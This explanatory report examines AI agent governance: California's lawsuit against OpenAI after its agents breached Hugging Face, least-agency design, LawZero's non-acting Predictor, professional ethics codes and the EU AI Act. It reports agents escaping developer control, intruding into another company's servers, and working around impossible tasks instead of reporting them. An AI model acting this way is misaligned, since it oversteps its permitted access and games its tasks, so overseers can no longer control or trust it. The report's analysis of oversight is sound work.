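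The lawsuit against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and business arms, relies on two parts of California law. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, which here means the safety of people and institutions that depend on connected computers. The state argues that these people and institutions should not have to "bear the cost" of protecting themselves from unsafe experiments, which is an argument about externalities, though the complaint doesn't use the word.

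According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The two sides also appear to differ on how OpenAI learned of the July attack. California says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, days later. In its August account, OpenAI credits its own alert of 19 July. Hugging Face had already detected and announced the intrusion by then, so in both accounts it found the attack before OpenAI did.

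California wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, repayment of money, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The penalties could be small. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, they would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), about what METR used in computing credits in six days. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for example by the number of people a misleading statement reached. The orders and the surrender of profits are more likely than the penalties to change how OpenAI works.

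*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) includes a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson, who says the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He points to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. The fact that other labs face the same problem doesn't excuse OpenAI for letting its agents reach Hugging Face's servers, but it does weaken the claim that OpenAI's culture in particular was to blame.

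The case is at an early stage, and the court has not decided whether the allegations are true. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta explained the case in his newsletter on 22 November. If the case proceeds and the state obtains OpenAI's internal messages and schedules, they could provide the direct evidence about haste that is now missing. The breach has also prompted bills in Congress.

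### Where the computing went

OpenAI slowed down after the breach and published figures on what happened. On 20 July it shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with new restrictions. For two weeks, it also stopped using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train its newest models intended for deployment.

On 7 August, OpenAI imposed a second restriction, requiring researchers to run Astra, its next generation of models, in more secure environments because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published on 6 September, reports that in the week after the restriction, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while that allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall.

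The three percentages are enough to work out roughly how the total was divided. If total computing before the restriction is 100, the figures are:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

The restriction more than halved the work on one class of models but reduced the total by only about 2%, an example of leakage within a single company. The rule covered Astra, and researchers could put the same chips to other uses without evading it. Computing is expensive, so leaving the chips idle would have been a waste. OpenAI describes the pattern as consistent with substitution. The Next Web calls the figures "a measurement of what a safety restriction achieves inside one company".

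That reading is too strong, because the figures measure computing and the restriction was meant to reduce risk. If each unit of computing carried a risk of 10 on Astra and 1 on other models (invented numbers), total risk would have fallen from about 329 to 191, or by 42%, although total computing barely changed. The Astra work that continued had also moved to more secure environments, which should have lowered its risk further.

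The shift would have increased total risk only if a unit of computing was at least 18% riskier on the other models than on Astra (15.1 ÷ 12.8 = 1.18). That seems unlikely on average, since Astra was the more capable class, but it is conceivable for a particular model. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was comparable in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had to quarantine it. Moving work away from the most powerful model helps only if the company also monitors the others properly. OpenAI's new rules partly address this by requiring monitors for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

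There are also reasons to doubt the 85% figure, which covers one week and only the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. Most of the Astra computing between 20 July and 6 August had gone to testing the new security measures, so some of the later fall may have occurred because those tests had finished. The figure also describes the August restriction, not the two-week pause, which stopped different work.

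A limit on total computing would have prevented this kind of leakage, but it would also have stopped harmless research. It could not have prevented leakage to other companies, which OpenAI's figures don't cover. The figures also don't show how much the restrictions slowed progress. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the August restriction, and hasn't said when it would have released the model without the breach.

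## Design rules against needless autonomy, and AI that does not act

OpenAI tightened the controls on its agents only after they had broken into another company. Developers can also act much earlier, by giving a system less autonomy or not building an agent.

### Least agency

One version of this rule comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced its list for agents in December 2025, along with a principle called "least agency". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains this principle as giving agents only the autonomy they need to perform safe, bounded tasks.

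The name "least agency" echoes "least privilege", an older security rule that gives a program access only to what its job requires. Auth0, which sells login software, argues that least privilege is no longer enough because agents can also act autonomously. If a shop uses an agent for refunds, least privilege determines whether the agent can reach the payment system, while least agency determines whether it can pay a refund without asking. An agent with access only to refunds could still pay the wrong people for hours.

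Anthropic gave similar advice a year earlier in "Building effective agents". Willison quoted its recommendation of "finding the simplest solution possible, and only increasing complexity when needed", which may mean not building an agent.

A team that cared only about simplicity could end up with more autonomy than the task needs. A developer can let an agent pay refunds alone just by connecting it to the payment system. Making it wait for approval also requires a queue, a screen for staff and somebody to read the requests. Both rules are also voluntary and let the developer decide what a task needs.

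### A refund desk

Suppose an online shop receives 1,000 refund requests a month (all numbers here are invented). The only mistake counted is refusing a customer who deserves a refund. Each such refusal costs the shop 10 to put right and the customer 30 in time and trouble.

The developer first sorts the requests. The shop's records are enough to settle 800 of them, because they show that the parcel came back within 30 days. The other 200 are unusual, such as one about a damaged gift with no receipt.

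Next, the developer tries the simplest design. A fixed program handles the routine requests for 0.10 each and gets 0.5% wrong. Staff handle the unusual ones for 6 each and get 3% wrong.

The developer then considers an agent, which costs 0.40 a request and can read a complaint, look at a photograph and check the courier's records. It gets 2% of routine requests wrong and 12% of unusual ones. Having a person check its proposal costs another 1.60 and catches three-quarters of its mistakes.

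| Design | Running cost | Mistakes | Cost to shop | Cost to customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program, with staff for unusual requests | 1,280 | 10 | 1,380 | 300 | 1,680 |
| Agent proposes and a person approves, for all requests | 2,000 | 10 | 2,100 | 300 | 2,400 |
| Agent decides all requests alone | 400 | 40 | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Fixed program, with agent and approval for unusual requests | 480 | 10 | 580 | 300 | 880 |
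| Fixed program, with agent alone for unusual requests | 160 | 28 | 440 | 840 | 1,280 |

The fixed program is cheaper and more accurate for routine requests, so they don't need an agent. The agent is useful for unusual requests because staff can check its proposal faster than they can work out the answer themselves. Total cost is lowest when the agent handles only unusual requests and staff approve its proposals.

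But the shop would save 140 a month by dropping the approval step, while its customers would lose 540. Approval is worthwhile if the agent gets more than about 5% of unusual requests wrong, or more than about 21% if only the shop's costs count. So two people could sincerely apply least agency and disagree about how much autonomy the task needs, because they count different costs.

The right amount of autonomy also changes as models improve. If the agent got only 3% of unusual requests wrong, as the staff do, letting it decide alone would be better for everyone taken together. The shop could still keep some fixed limits, such as never refunding more than the customer paid or sending money to a different card. A program outside the model can enforce these at almost no cost, even if a fraudster's message tricks the agent.

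### Why organisations stop building

The refund calculation assumes that somebody asks whether to use an agent before building one. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why organisations decline to build AI systems or abandon them. They reviewed about 160 academic, industry and press sources and sorted the reasons into six categories. They looked for those reasons in 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents, and in a survey of 28 people who work on AI.

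| Reason | Examples | Incident database (91 systems) | Survey (12 abandoned systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | Discrimination, loss of privacy | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback from people affected | Public backlash, objections from employees | 45–48 | 6 |
| Law | Data protection, liability | 37–38 | 1 |
| Development problems | Poor data, weak performance | 23–26 | 11 |
| Organisational problems | New priorities, little support from leaders | 3–10 | 8 |
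| Lack of resources | Money, computing, expertise | 4 | 6 |

A system can appear in several rows, and the ranges show where the paper's text and table differ. The survey column leaves out five systems that respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned but didn't.

Ethical concerns played a part in 89% of the database cases but only 25% of the survey cases. The database overstates their importance, because it collects harms and controversies that became public, and 85% of the systems in it were already in use when their owners dropped them. The survey is better evidence about projects abandoned without publicity, but 12 cases from volunteers are too few for a reliable percentage. None of the 12 was stopped by ethical concerns alone, since all three cases that involved them also had development problems.

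Public explanations can also leave out ethics. Critics said Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, produced misinformation. When Stanford withdrew it, a spokesperson publicly mentioned only the cost of maintaining it.

Chappidi and Singh suggest using costs to discourage harmful projects, for example by reminding managers what a privacy lawsuit would cost. This is good advice where harming others eventually costs the company money. It wouldn't help the refund shop's customers, since the shop saves money by dropping approval.

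The study covers AI systems in general, and research on abandoned agent projects is scarce. The survey cases closest to agents are a chatbot for public-assistance applications and an online shopping tool with web search. Both had development problems and too few resources, and the chatbot also raised ethical concerns. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agent projects fail, but they suggest that a company may abandon an agent because it works badly or costs too much, well before anyone considers its effects on outsiders.

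Abandonment is often temporary or partial. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued operating them in Pittsburgh. Respondents from three of the survey projects said it was cheaper or easier to have someone else build the system, so a team that decides not to build a system may still buy one. In a project to extract details from leases, one respondent warned the client about invented answers, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". Most respondents reported no set process for deciding whether to build, so even a one-page least-agency check might prompt a discussion that many teams never have.

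### Microsoft's draft code

Least agency limits what an agent can reach and decide. Microsoft also wants to shape how its models behave when no outside control stops them. In September 2026 it opened a public consultation on a 37-page draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Unlike a professional body's code of ethics for engineers, this code governs models.

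THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must count any violation of the code as a failure. Completing a task by breaking a rule therefore counts as a failure.

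Suppose the shop's software blocks refunds above 100, and a customer should get 120. An agent trained only to finish the task might pay 60 twice. Under Microsoft's code, it should report that it can't make the payment. When OpenAI's agents met impossible tasks in July 2026, they looked for a way round them instead of reporting the problem.

Microsoft has not used the draft code in training, so there is no evidence yet on whether it works. The company plans to revise the text and use it to guide development from 2027. Training a model to follow the rule is also harder than writing it. If training penalises only the violations that Microsoft detects, a model could learn to commit undetected ones.

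The code is also limited to Microsoft's own models and does not bind the other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, as Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*. A customer who found the code inconvenient could switch to one of those models without leaving Microsoft's cloud.

Microsoft AI's earlier statement, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, is closer to least agency. It favours systems that address particular problems, usually in a single field, over an unlimited system "with high degrees of autonomy".

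### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the computer scientists behind modern AI, wants to build a very capable AI that predicts but does not act. He launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (what a system is able to do). It hopes to increase intelligence while minimising goals and affordances.

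LawZero calls its design Scientist AI. Its central part, the Predictor, would take a statement and return the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the answer might be 0.05.

The separation from action begins with the training data. An ordinary language model learns to continue human writing, including passages in which people lie, scheme or fight to survive, and it may pick up the same habits. LawZero would label most text as something a particular person said at a particular time. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that if a company states that its product is safe, the data would record only that the company said so. The Predictor would have to estimate from all the evidence whether the product is safe. Only direct measurements, the results of running code and proven mathematics would enter the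 data as facts.

LawZero would also score the Predictor only on how well its probabilities fit a fixed set of data, regardless of what happens after somebody uses a prediction, so training would never reward it for changing the world. A system that was rewarded for outcomes during training could learn to make its own predictions come true. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict Brazil's result. He can be accurate by predicting a loss and then playing badly.

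The Predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers if somebody asked, and LawZero would use those forecasts as a safety check. Software around the Predictor would ask how likely some listed harm is if it releases an answer, and how likely the harm is if it doesn't. In the version described by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the software withholds the answer if

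ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] > α

Here p₁ is the probability of harm if the software answers, p₀ is the probability if it doesn't, and α is a threshold that people choose. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a method would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance of harm from answering at 30%. Suppose the chance without an answer is 1%. Answering then raises the odds of harm from 1:99 to 3:7, a factor of about 42, and the left side of the formula is 3.7. If the threshold is 1, the software withholds the answer.

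This test measures relative risk, so an answer that raised the chance of harm from 30% to 45% would score only 0.65 and pass. The designers might therefore want to limit total risk as well. People must also decide which harms to list.

The same check could apply to an agent's actions. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts what would happen. At the refund desk, the Predictor could estimate the chance that a payment is fraudulent. *AI Safety* recommends using other, partly independent controls alongside it.

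### What LawZero has proved and built

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They reason that a harmful plan could pass the safety check only if the Predictor underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible Predictors would do this by accident, and nothing in the training would favour those that did.

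Suppose a plan succeeds only if the Predictor underestimates the danger in ten separate checks, and each underestimate has a one-in-ten chance. If the errors are independent, the plan has a one-in-ten-billion chance of passing all the checks. If a single flaw causes all ten errors, the chance is one in ten. The proof therefore depends heavily on the assumption that coordinated errors are rare. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes from too little data or computing, or deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor.

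Older proposals for an AI "oracle", a system that only answers questions, often relied on confining a superintelligence that already existed. LawZero instead wants to train a system that is unlikely to develop preferences. This is more ambitious, and much of it is still theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what data labelling must achieve but have no finished algorithm for it.

LawZero's published experiments use existing language models of modest size, with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In one, the models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. That result may help people study whether a model can tell that it is in training, but the experiment doesn't test the Predictor. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components of the design. In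 November, Be Giant still described Scientist AI as under construction.

### Advisers and agents

A company can choose a system that gives advice without waiting for Scientist AI. In an essay published in the Gulf Times, Daron Acemoglu, co-author of the adoption model described earlier, contrasts "AI as adviser", which leaves decisions to people, with "autonomous AI", which makes decisions for them. He argues that people learn and find purpose by making decisions, and that autonomous agents would automate more jobs than AI advisers would.

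His most original argument concerns bargaining. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sale would give a buyer and a seller a gain of 100 to share. If both are willing to compromise, they get 50 each. If only the buyer refuses, the seller settles for 20 and the buyer gets 80. If both refuse, there is no sale and both get nothing. Most people lack the nerve to risk that, or worry about their reputation, but a company could train an agent never to compromise. At first, companies with such agents would gain at other people's expense. Once everyone had one, many useful deals would fail. An AI that only gave advice might also recommend refusing, but the person it advised could still compromise.

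The problem isn't unique to AI, since supermarkets don't negotiate their prices either. Developers could also train agents to make concessions. Acemoglu's argument is strongest where one side has few alternatives, such as a small supplier with a single large customer. It supports keeping a person in charge of final offers in those cases, but it doesn't justify banning agents that book meeting rooms.

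His argument about jobs is also less clear-cut than the distinction suggests. A firm may employ fewer people if an AI adviser makes each worker twice as productive, even though a person still makes every decision.

### Pressure to add autonomy

Turning a predictor into an agent can be easy. A short program could list possible actions, use the Predictor to find the one most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out and repeat. Bengio and colleagues accept this and state that their guarantees do not prevent people from using the Predictor inside an agent. LawZero itself expects Scientist AI to provide guardrails for agents.

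LawZero replies that the goal would then be in ordinary code, which people can inspect, and that the software would check each action before carrying it out. This would be an improvement over a goal hidden inside a model. But someone with a copy of the Predictor could remove the check. The design mainly addresses goals that nobody intended, so restrictions on who can copy or modify the Predictor would still be necessary.

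Customers may also prefer a product that does the whole job. If an AI only advises a shop to pay 1,000 refunds, the shop still has to make the payments. The principle of least agency allows a fixed program to make these routine payments. Judging by Zapier's survey, demand for fully independent agents seems weaker than much of the advertising suggests, though some companies may be waiting for more reliable agents.

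A Predictor could also be sold as a safety check inside other companies' agents, which would suit buyers who want AI that acts. This might make agents safer without reducing their number, and companies could even become more confident about agents and use more of them.

The earlier objection that people approve requests out of habit applies to the refund desk too. OWASP's list includes agents that exploit people's trust, which Auth0 describes as agents using their humanlike and persuasive qualities to manipulate users into unsafe actions. If the refund staff caught none of the agent's mistakes on unusual requests, mistakes would rise from 10 to 28 and the total cost from 880 to 1,600. The total would be 320 higher than if the agent decided those requests alone, because the shop would still be paying staff to approve them.

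Asking staff for fewer approvals should help, and the combined design needs only 200 a month instead of 1,000. The shop could also slip in ten proposals a month that it knows are wrong and count how many the staff reject. If they reject only two, the shop can show them fewer cases with better evidence, or give the unusual requests back to people to decide from scratch.

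## Professional codes of ethics and whether they change what developers do

A limit on an agent's autonomy is of little use if developers drop it when a manager wants to release the product sooner. Professional codes of ethics put developers' duty to the public before their employer's schedule. These codes already exist and are inexpensive, but there is little evidence that reading one changes what a developer decides.

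### What the codes require

The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, makes the public good "the paramount consideration" (ACM, 2018). Members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) promise much the same about public safety, health and welfare in a shorter code. The ACM code predates today's AI agents, but several of its clauses fit them well.

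Suppose a company has built an agent that books and cancels clinic appointments. Testing needs another three weeks, but a manager tells an engineer to release the agent on Monday.

| ACM clause | Requirement | Applied to Monday's release |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, on harm | Consider everyone whom the decision affects | Patients count, as well as the clinics that pay |
| 2.5, on risk | If nobody can reliably predict a system's risks, reassess them often or don't deploy it | Wait, or release the agent and keep testing |
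| 2.6, on assignments | Judge whether the work is feasible and advisable | The engineer may decline to do it |
| 2.3, on rules | Challenge an unethical rule through existing channels before breaking it | Object to the manager, then to someone more senior |
| 1.2, on reporting | Report signs of risk, and perhaps blow the whistle if leaders do nothing | Check the facts, then consider going outside the company |
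| 3.7, on infrastructure | Leaders must monitor how far society has come to depend on a system | Take more care as clinics close their phone lines |

The code is much clearer about whether the engineer should speak up than about whether the agent should be released. Clause 2.5 presents monitoring as an alternative to withholding release, so a manager could release the agent, promise to monitor it closely, and claim to have complied. Under the confidentiality clause, the engineer should disclose evidence of a violation only to appropriate authorities, which probably rules out posting the test results online.

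The IEEE code requires members to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public, and forbids them to retaliate against a person who reports a violation. It has no clause on declining unsafe work. The firmest rule comes from an older document, the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, which ACM wrote with IEEE's Computer Society. Its full version allows engineers to approve software only if they have good reason to believe it is safe and has passed appropriate tests. By that rule, the engineer should not approve Monday's release.

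Professional codes address haste more than needless autonomy. Under the ACM code, members should consider whether their work will meet social needs and accept that "the best option may be to not implement the system" if harm is predictable. But a developer who built an agent that handled bookings slightly worse than a form would hardly violate either clause.

### What ACM and IEEE have said about agents

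ACM's policy committee for Europe published a brief on agents in October 2025. ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025) summarises it as a call for oversight that continues while an agent is running, and for amendments to the European Union's AI Act. This is close in spirit to clause 2.5, but the recommendations are mostly for lawmakers and would give little help to an engineer working to a deadline.

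In an IEEE survey of 400 technology leaders, 96% expected agentic AI to accelerate in 2026, according to PEX Network's *IEEE study*. That is a forecast, not a judgment about whether faster adoption would be wise. *PARs Under Development*, from IEEE's standards association, lists draft standards for ethics oversight of AI projects, including one on qualifying individuals and one on certifying organisations. Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE, 2026) revised its code of conduct in April, partly because of AI.

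### An experiment with the ACM code

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether showing people the ACM code affects what they say they would do. The participants were 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half (29 students and 49 professionals) read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The rest read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

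Everyone then responded to 11 vignettes, each describing a dilemma with two possible actions and an "unsure" option. The researchers adapted seven from questions developers had posted on a forum and four from an older study of business students. The topics included code quality, honesty to customers and the duty to report a problem.

The researchers analysed students and professionals separately and found no statistically significant difference on any vignette between those who had seen the code and those who had not. Excluding two students who had barely looked at the material did not change this result. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars reduced emissions only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write software that evaded a test, as were 21 of the 56 who had not.

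The null result is weaker than it may sound, because the groups were small. On the vignette about reporting a problem, 71% of professionals with the code and 59% of those without it picked the same option, and even that gap was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the study had a good chance of detecting an effect on a single vignette only if the code changed the answers of at least about a quarter of the professionals. So the experiment is decent evidence against a large effect but can't rule out a modest one.

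The comparison group had also just read that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured the effect of adding ACM's text to a general reminder. That may be smaller than the effect of the text alone. Real dilemmas also usually offer more than two choices. However, the conditions favored the code, since participants had just seen it and risked nothing by giving the ethical answer. It would probably have less influence on an engineer who last read it at university and depends on a salary.

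A more encouraging side finding was that none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would write the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that linking a decision to a notorious case may work better than a list of principles. But students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already have been more cautious.

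Earlier research in other fields is divided. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two that found no significant effect. They also cite a 2010 meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, which helps explain the disagreement. It found no detectable effect from merely having a code, but fewer unethical choices where organisations enforced one.

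*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023), a study of software developers, collected the ethical concerns of 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees. Many had recognised a problem but lacked the power to fix it, because of insecure jobs or their employer's incentives. Volkswagen's engineers were in a similar position. They objected to management but did not go to the authorities, and the excess pollution from the cars caused an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States alone. The engineers already knew about the problem, so a clearer code of ethics would not have given them new information.

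### Why doctors and licensed engineers comply

A doctor needs a licence to practise. A medical board can take it away for serious misconduct, and the doctor then can't practise at any other hospital in that jurisdiction. A patient can also sue, and the court will usually compare the doctor's conduct with that of a reasonably competent doctor, so the profession's standards help determine whether the doctor is liable. Licensed engineering works similarly. In the United States, a licensed engineer has to sign and seal the plans for a public bridge, so a manager who wants to skip a safety check has to find a licensed engineer willing to risk a career over it.

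Most software developers need no licence, so a company can give the work of releasing a product to anyone able to do it. American courts have also mostly declined to recognise a separate malpractice standard for programmers. Victims can sue the company for ordinary negligence, but that gives the individual engineer little personal reason to refuse the work.

ACM can expel members who violate its code of ethics, but expulsion doesn't prevent them from working in software. Under a 2022 version of its enforcement procedures, which covered only members, sanctions ranged from a letter of admonishment to expulsion. Complaints normally had to arrive within 180 days, although the harm from an agent may take longer to come to light. According to an early 2023 article in Communications of the ACM, the society received five to ten complaints a year under the code, of which two to five were suitable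 for investigation.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the penalty matters. Suppose an engineer who refuses to go ahead with Monday's release has a 30% chance of losing their job, and would lose 50,000 in pay before finding another. The expected cost of refusing is 15,000. If the engineer goes ahead, there is a 2% chance of causing serious harm that somebody traces back to them.

- Expected cost of releasing, if the penalty is expulsion from ACM: close to 0
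- Expected cost of releasing, if the penalty is losing a licence worth 1,000,000 in future earnings: 2% × 1,000,000 = 20,000

Refusing is cheaper for an engineer who could lose a licence. But if the chance of being found out were 1%, the expected cost of releasing the agent would fall to 10,000, and the engineer would release it. Licensing therefore needs investigators to enforce it, and harm caused by agents is often hard to trace to one person's decision.

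### Licences and oaths for AI developers

Some proposals would license companies instead of people. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to the US Senate that a new agency license the development of the most capable models. This would put the duty on whoever sets the schedule, but it would not give a licensed company's engineers any new power to refuse work.

Licensing individual developers has been tried on a small scale. In 2013, NCEES, which writes the exams for American engineering licences, introduced an exam for software engineers. Only 81 people had taken it when NCEES announced that the exam would end in 2019. Few employers required the licence, so developers had little reason to get one. The low uptake is therefore better evidence about voluntary licensing than about compulsory licensing.

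A compulsory licence for everyone who works on agents would exclude many self-taught programmers and open-source volunteers, and examiners would struggle to keep up with a field that changes every few months. Companies could also move the work abroad. A licence would have done little about MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, because its operator only had to install free software.

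A narrower rule looks more promising. It could require a qualified person to approve an agent before it runs in a hospital or a power grid, while still letting anybody build one to sort invoices. IEEE's draft standard on qualifying individuals might eventually help define who is qualified. However, the company would still employ the person signing, who would need legal protection against dismissal for refusing. The approval could also easily become a formality, like those that supervisors click through.

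An oath would be easier to introduce than any of these measures. In 2018 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni drafted one for AI practitioners, adapted from the Hippocratic oath. A public promise may mean more to people than a document they have skimmed, and it shows colleagues who else is likely to object. But doctors who break their oath can lose their licences, while an AI developer who broke a similar one would face disapproval at most. There is therefore no strong reason to expect an oath to do much better than the code did in the experiment.

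### Refusing together

A manager can replace one engineer who refuses more easily than a few hundred. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter on military AI, "We Will Not Be Divided". The Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their systems in classified operations, according to HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*, and Anthropic had refused to drop its limits. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that the letter asked the leaders of both companies to keep refusing to let their systems be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people autonomously without human oversight.

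The Decoder initially counted nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google on the joint letter. By 10 March the letter had nearly 900 signatures, Fortune (2026) reported. The Decoder also reported that more than 100 Google AI employees had sent a separate letter to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist. A coalition of unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft made a similar appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

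The results were mixed. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that OpenAI's ideas for enforcing those limits included having researchers with security clearances track how the military used the technology, and keeping models in the cloud instead of installing them on devices such as autonomous weapons. Altman's statement came within about a day of the letter, so it is hard to tell whether the staff influenced him. OpenAI then made its own military deal, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*.

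The Pentagon didn't give way to Anthropic either. It designated the company a "supply chain risk", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Employees of rival companies, acting in a personal capacity, then filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left the company over the dispute, according to Fortune.

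The letter did at least address leakage, which a lone engineer can't. Its signers argued that the government was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in. If staff at both companies refuse, the customer can't simply switch between them, but it can still go to a third company. The 900 signers are also a tiny share of the two workforces. Their influence depends on how many of them would be hard to replace and on whether they would stop work, which signing the letter doesn't commit them to do.

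Pentagon officials had already complained that Anthropic's limits gave a private company too much influence over critical government work. The complaint is harder for employees to answer, because nobody elected them. They can reply that declining to build something doesn't forbid others to build it. A professional code won't settle the argument, because two engineers can both put the public good first and disagree about whether an autonomous weapon serves it. The letter concerned what customers do with AI, whereas a staff statement in July 2026 addressed the pace of development.

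### Whether codes work slowly

Defenders of codes can argue that a vignette study is the wrong way to measure their effect. A code may work over decades by shaping what universities teach, what employers require and what expert witnesses tell courts about good practice. Developers may then follow the code without having read it. If so, both groups in the experiment would already have absorbed the same norms, and showing the code to one group would change very little.

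Wolf's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* describes the ACM ethics committee's efforts in the year to June 2024 to bring the code into computing curricula, and tools to build ethics into companies' daily work. The International Federation for Information Processing had recently adopted the code as its own, and the committee was exploring how to apply it to people outside ACM. The report has no figures on whether developers behaved differently afterwards. The committee's listed projects had a combined budget of only $30,000, and just four of its 21 members were known to work in industry.

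The slow route is plausible, since people seldom remember where they learned a professional habit. To test it, researchers could follow graduates of courses with and without ethics training for several years, or compare companies before and after they started enforcing a code, and count how often each group released software with unfinished tests. The experiment does give some indication of how many developers knew of the ACM code itself. ACM adopted its first code in 1972, but in 2018 no more than 39 of the 105 experienced developers knew that it had one.

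## Laws in force in Europe, China and US states

A company that breaks a law may have to pay a fine or withdraw a product, whereas a developer who ignores a professional code usually loses nothing. As of December 2026, the European Union, China and California have rules that cover AI agents, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. Most of these rules require companies to publish or report something, and only a few could make a company wait.

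### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover them, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. A general-purpose model, such as the language model inside an agent, can do many kinds of task. The agent as a whole, with its tools and interface, is an AI system. If one company trains the model and another builds the agent, each has its own duties.

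Since August 2025, companies that release a new general-purpose model have had to document it and publish a summary of its training data. If the model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk", the company must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can put a model in this group because of its autonomy or use of tools. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

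The agent builder's duties depend mostly on what the agent is for. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside checks, such as a lift, or if it serves a listed purpose such as employment decisions or credit scoring. The list covers an agent that chooses which dental nurses to interview, but not one that moves dental appointments. The builder of a high-risk agent will have to manage its risks, keep technical records and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is also €15 million or 3% of turnover. For practices that the Act bans, such as harmful manipulation, it is €35 million or 7%.

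Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires builders to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the danger of trusting it too much, overrule it and stop it. More autonomous systems need stronger oversight measures, and the company using the system must choose an overseer with the right training and authority. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, but EU data protection law restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone.

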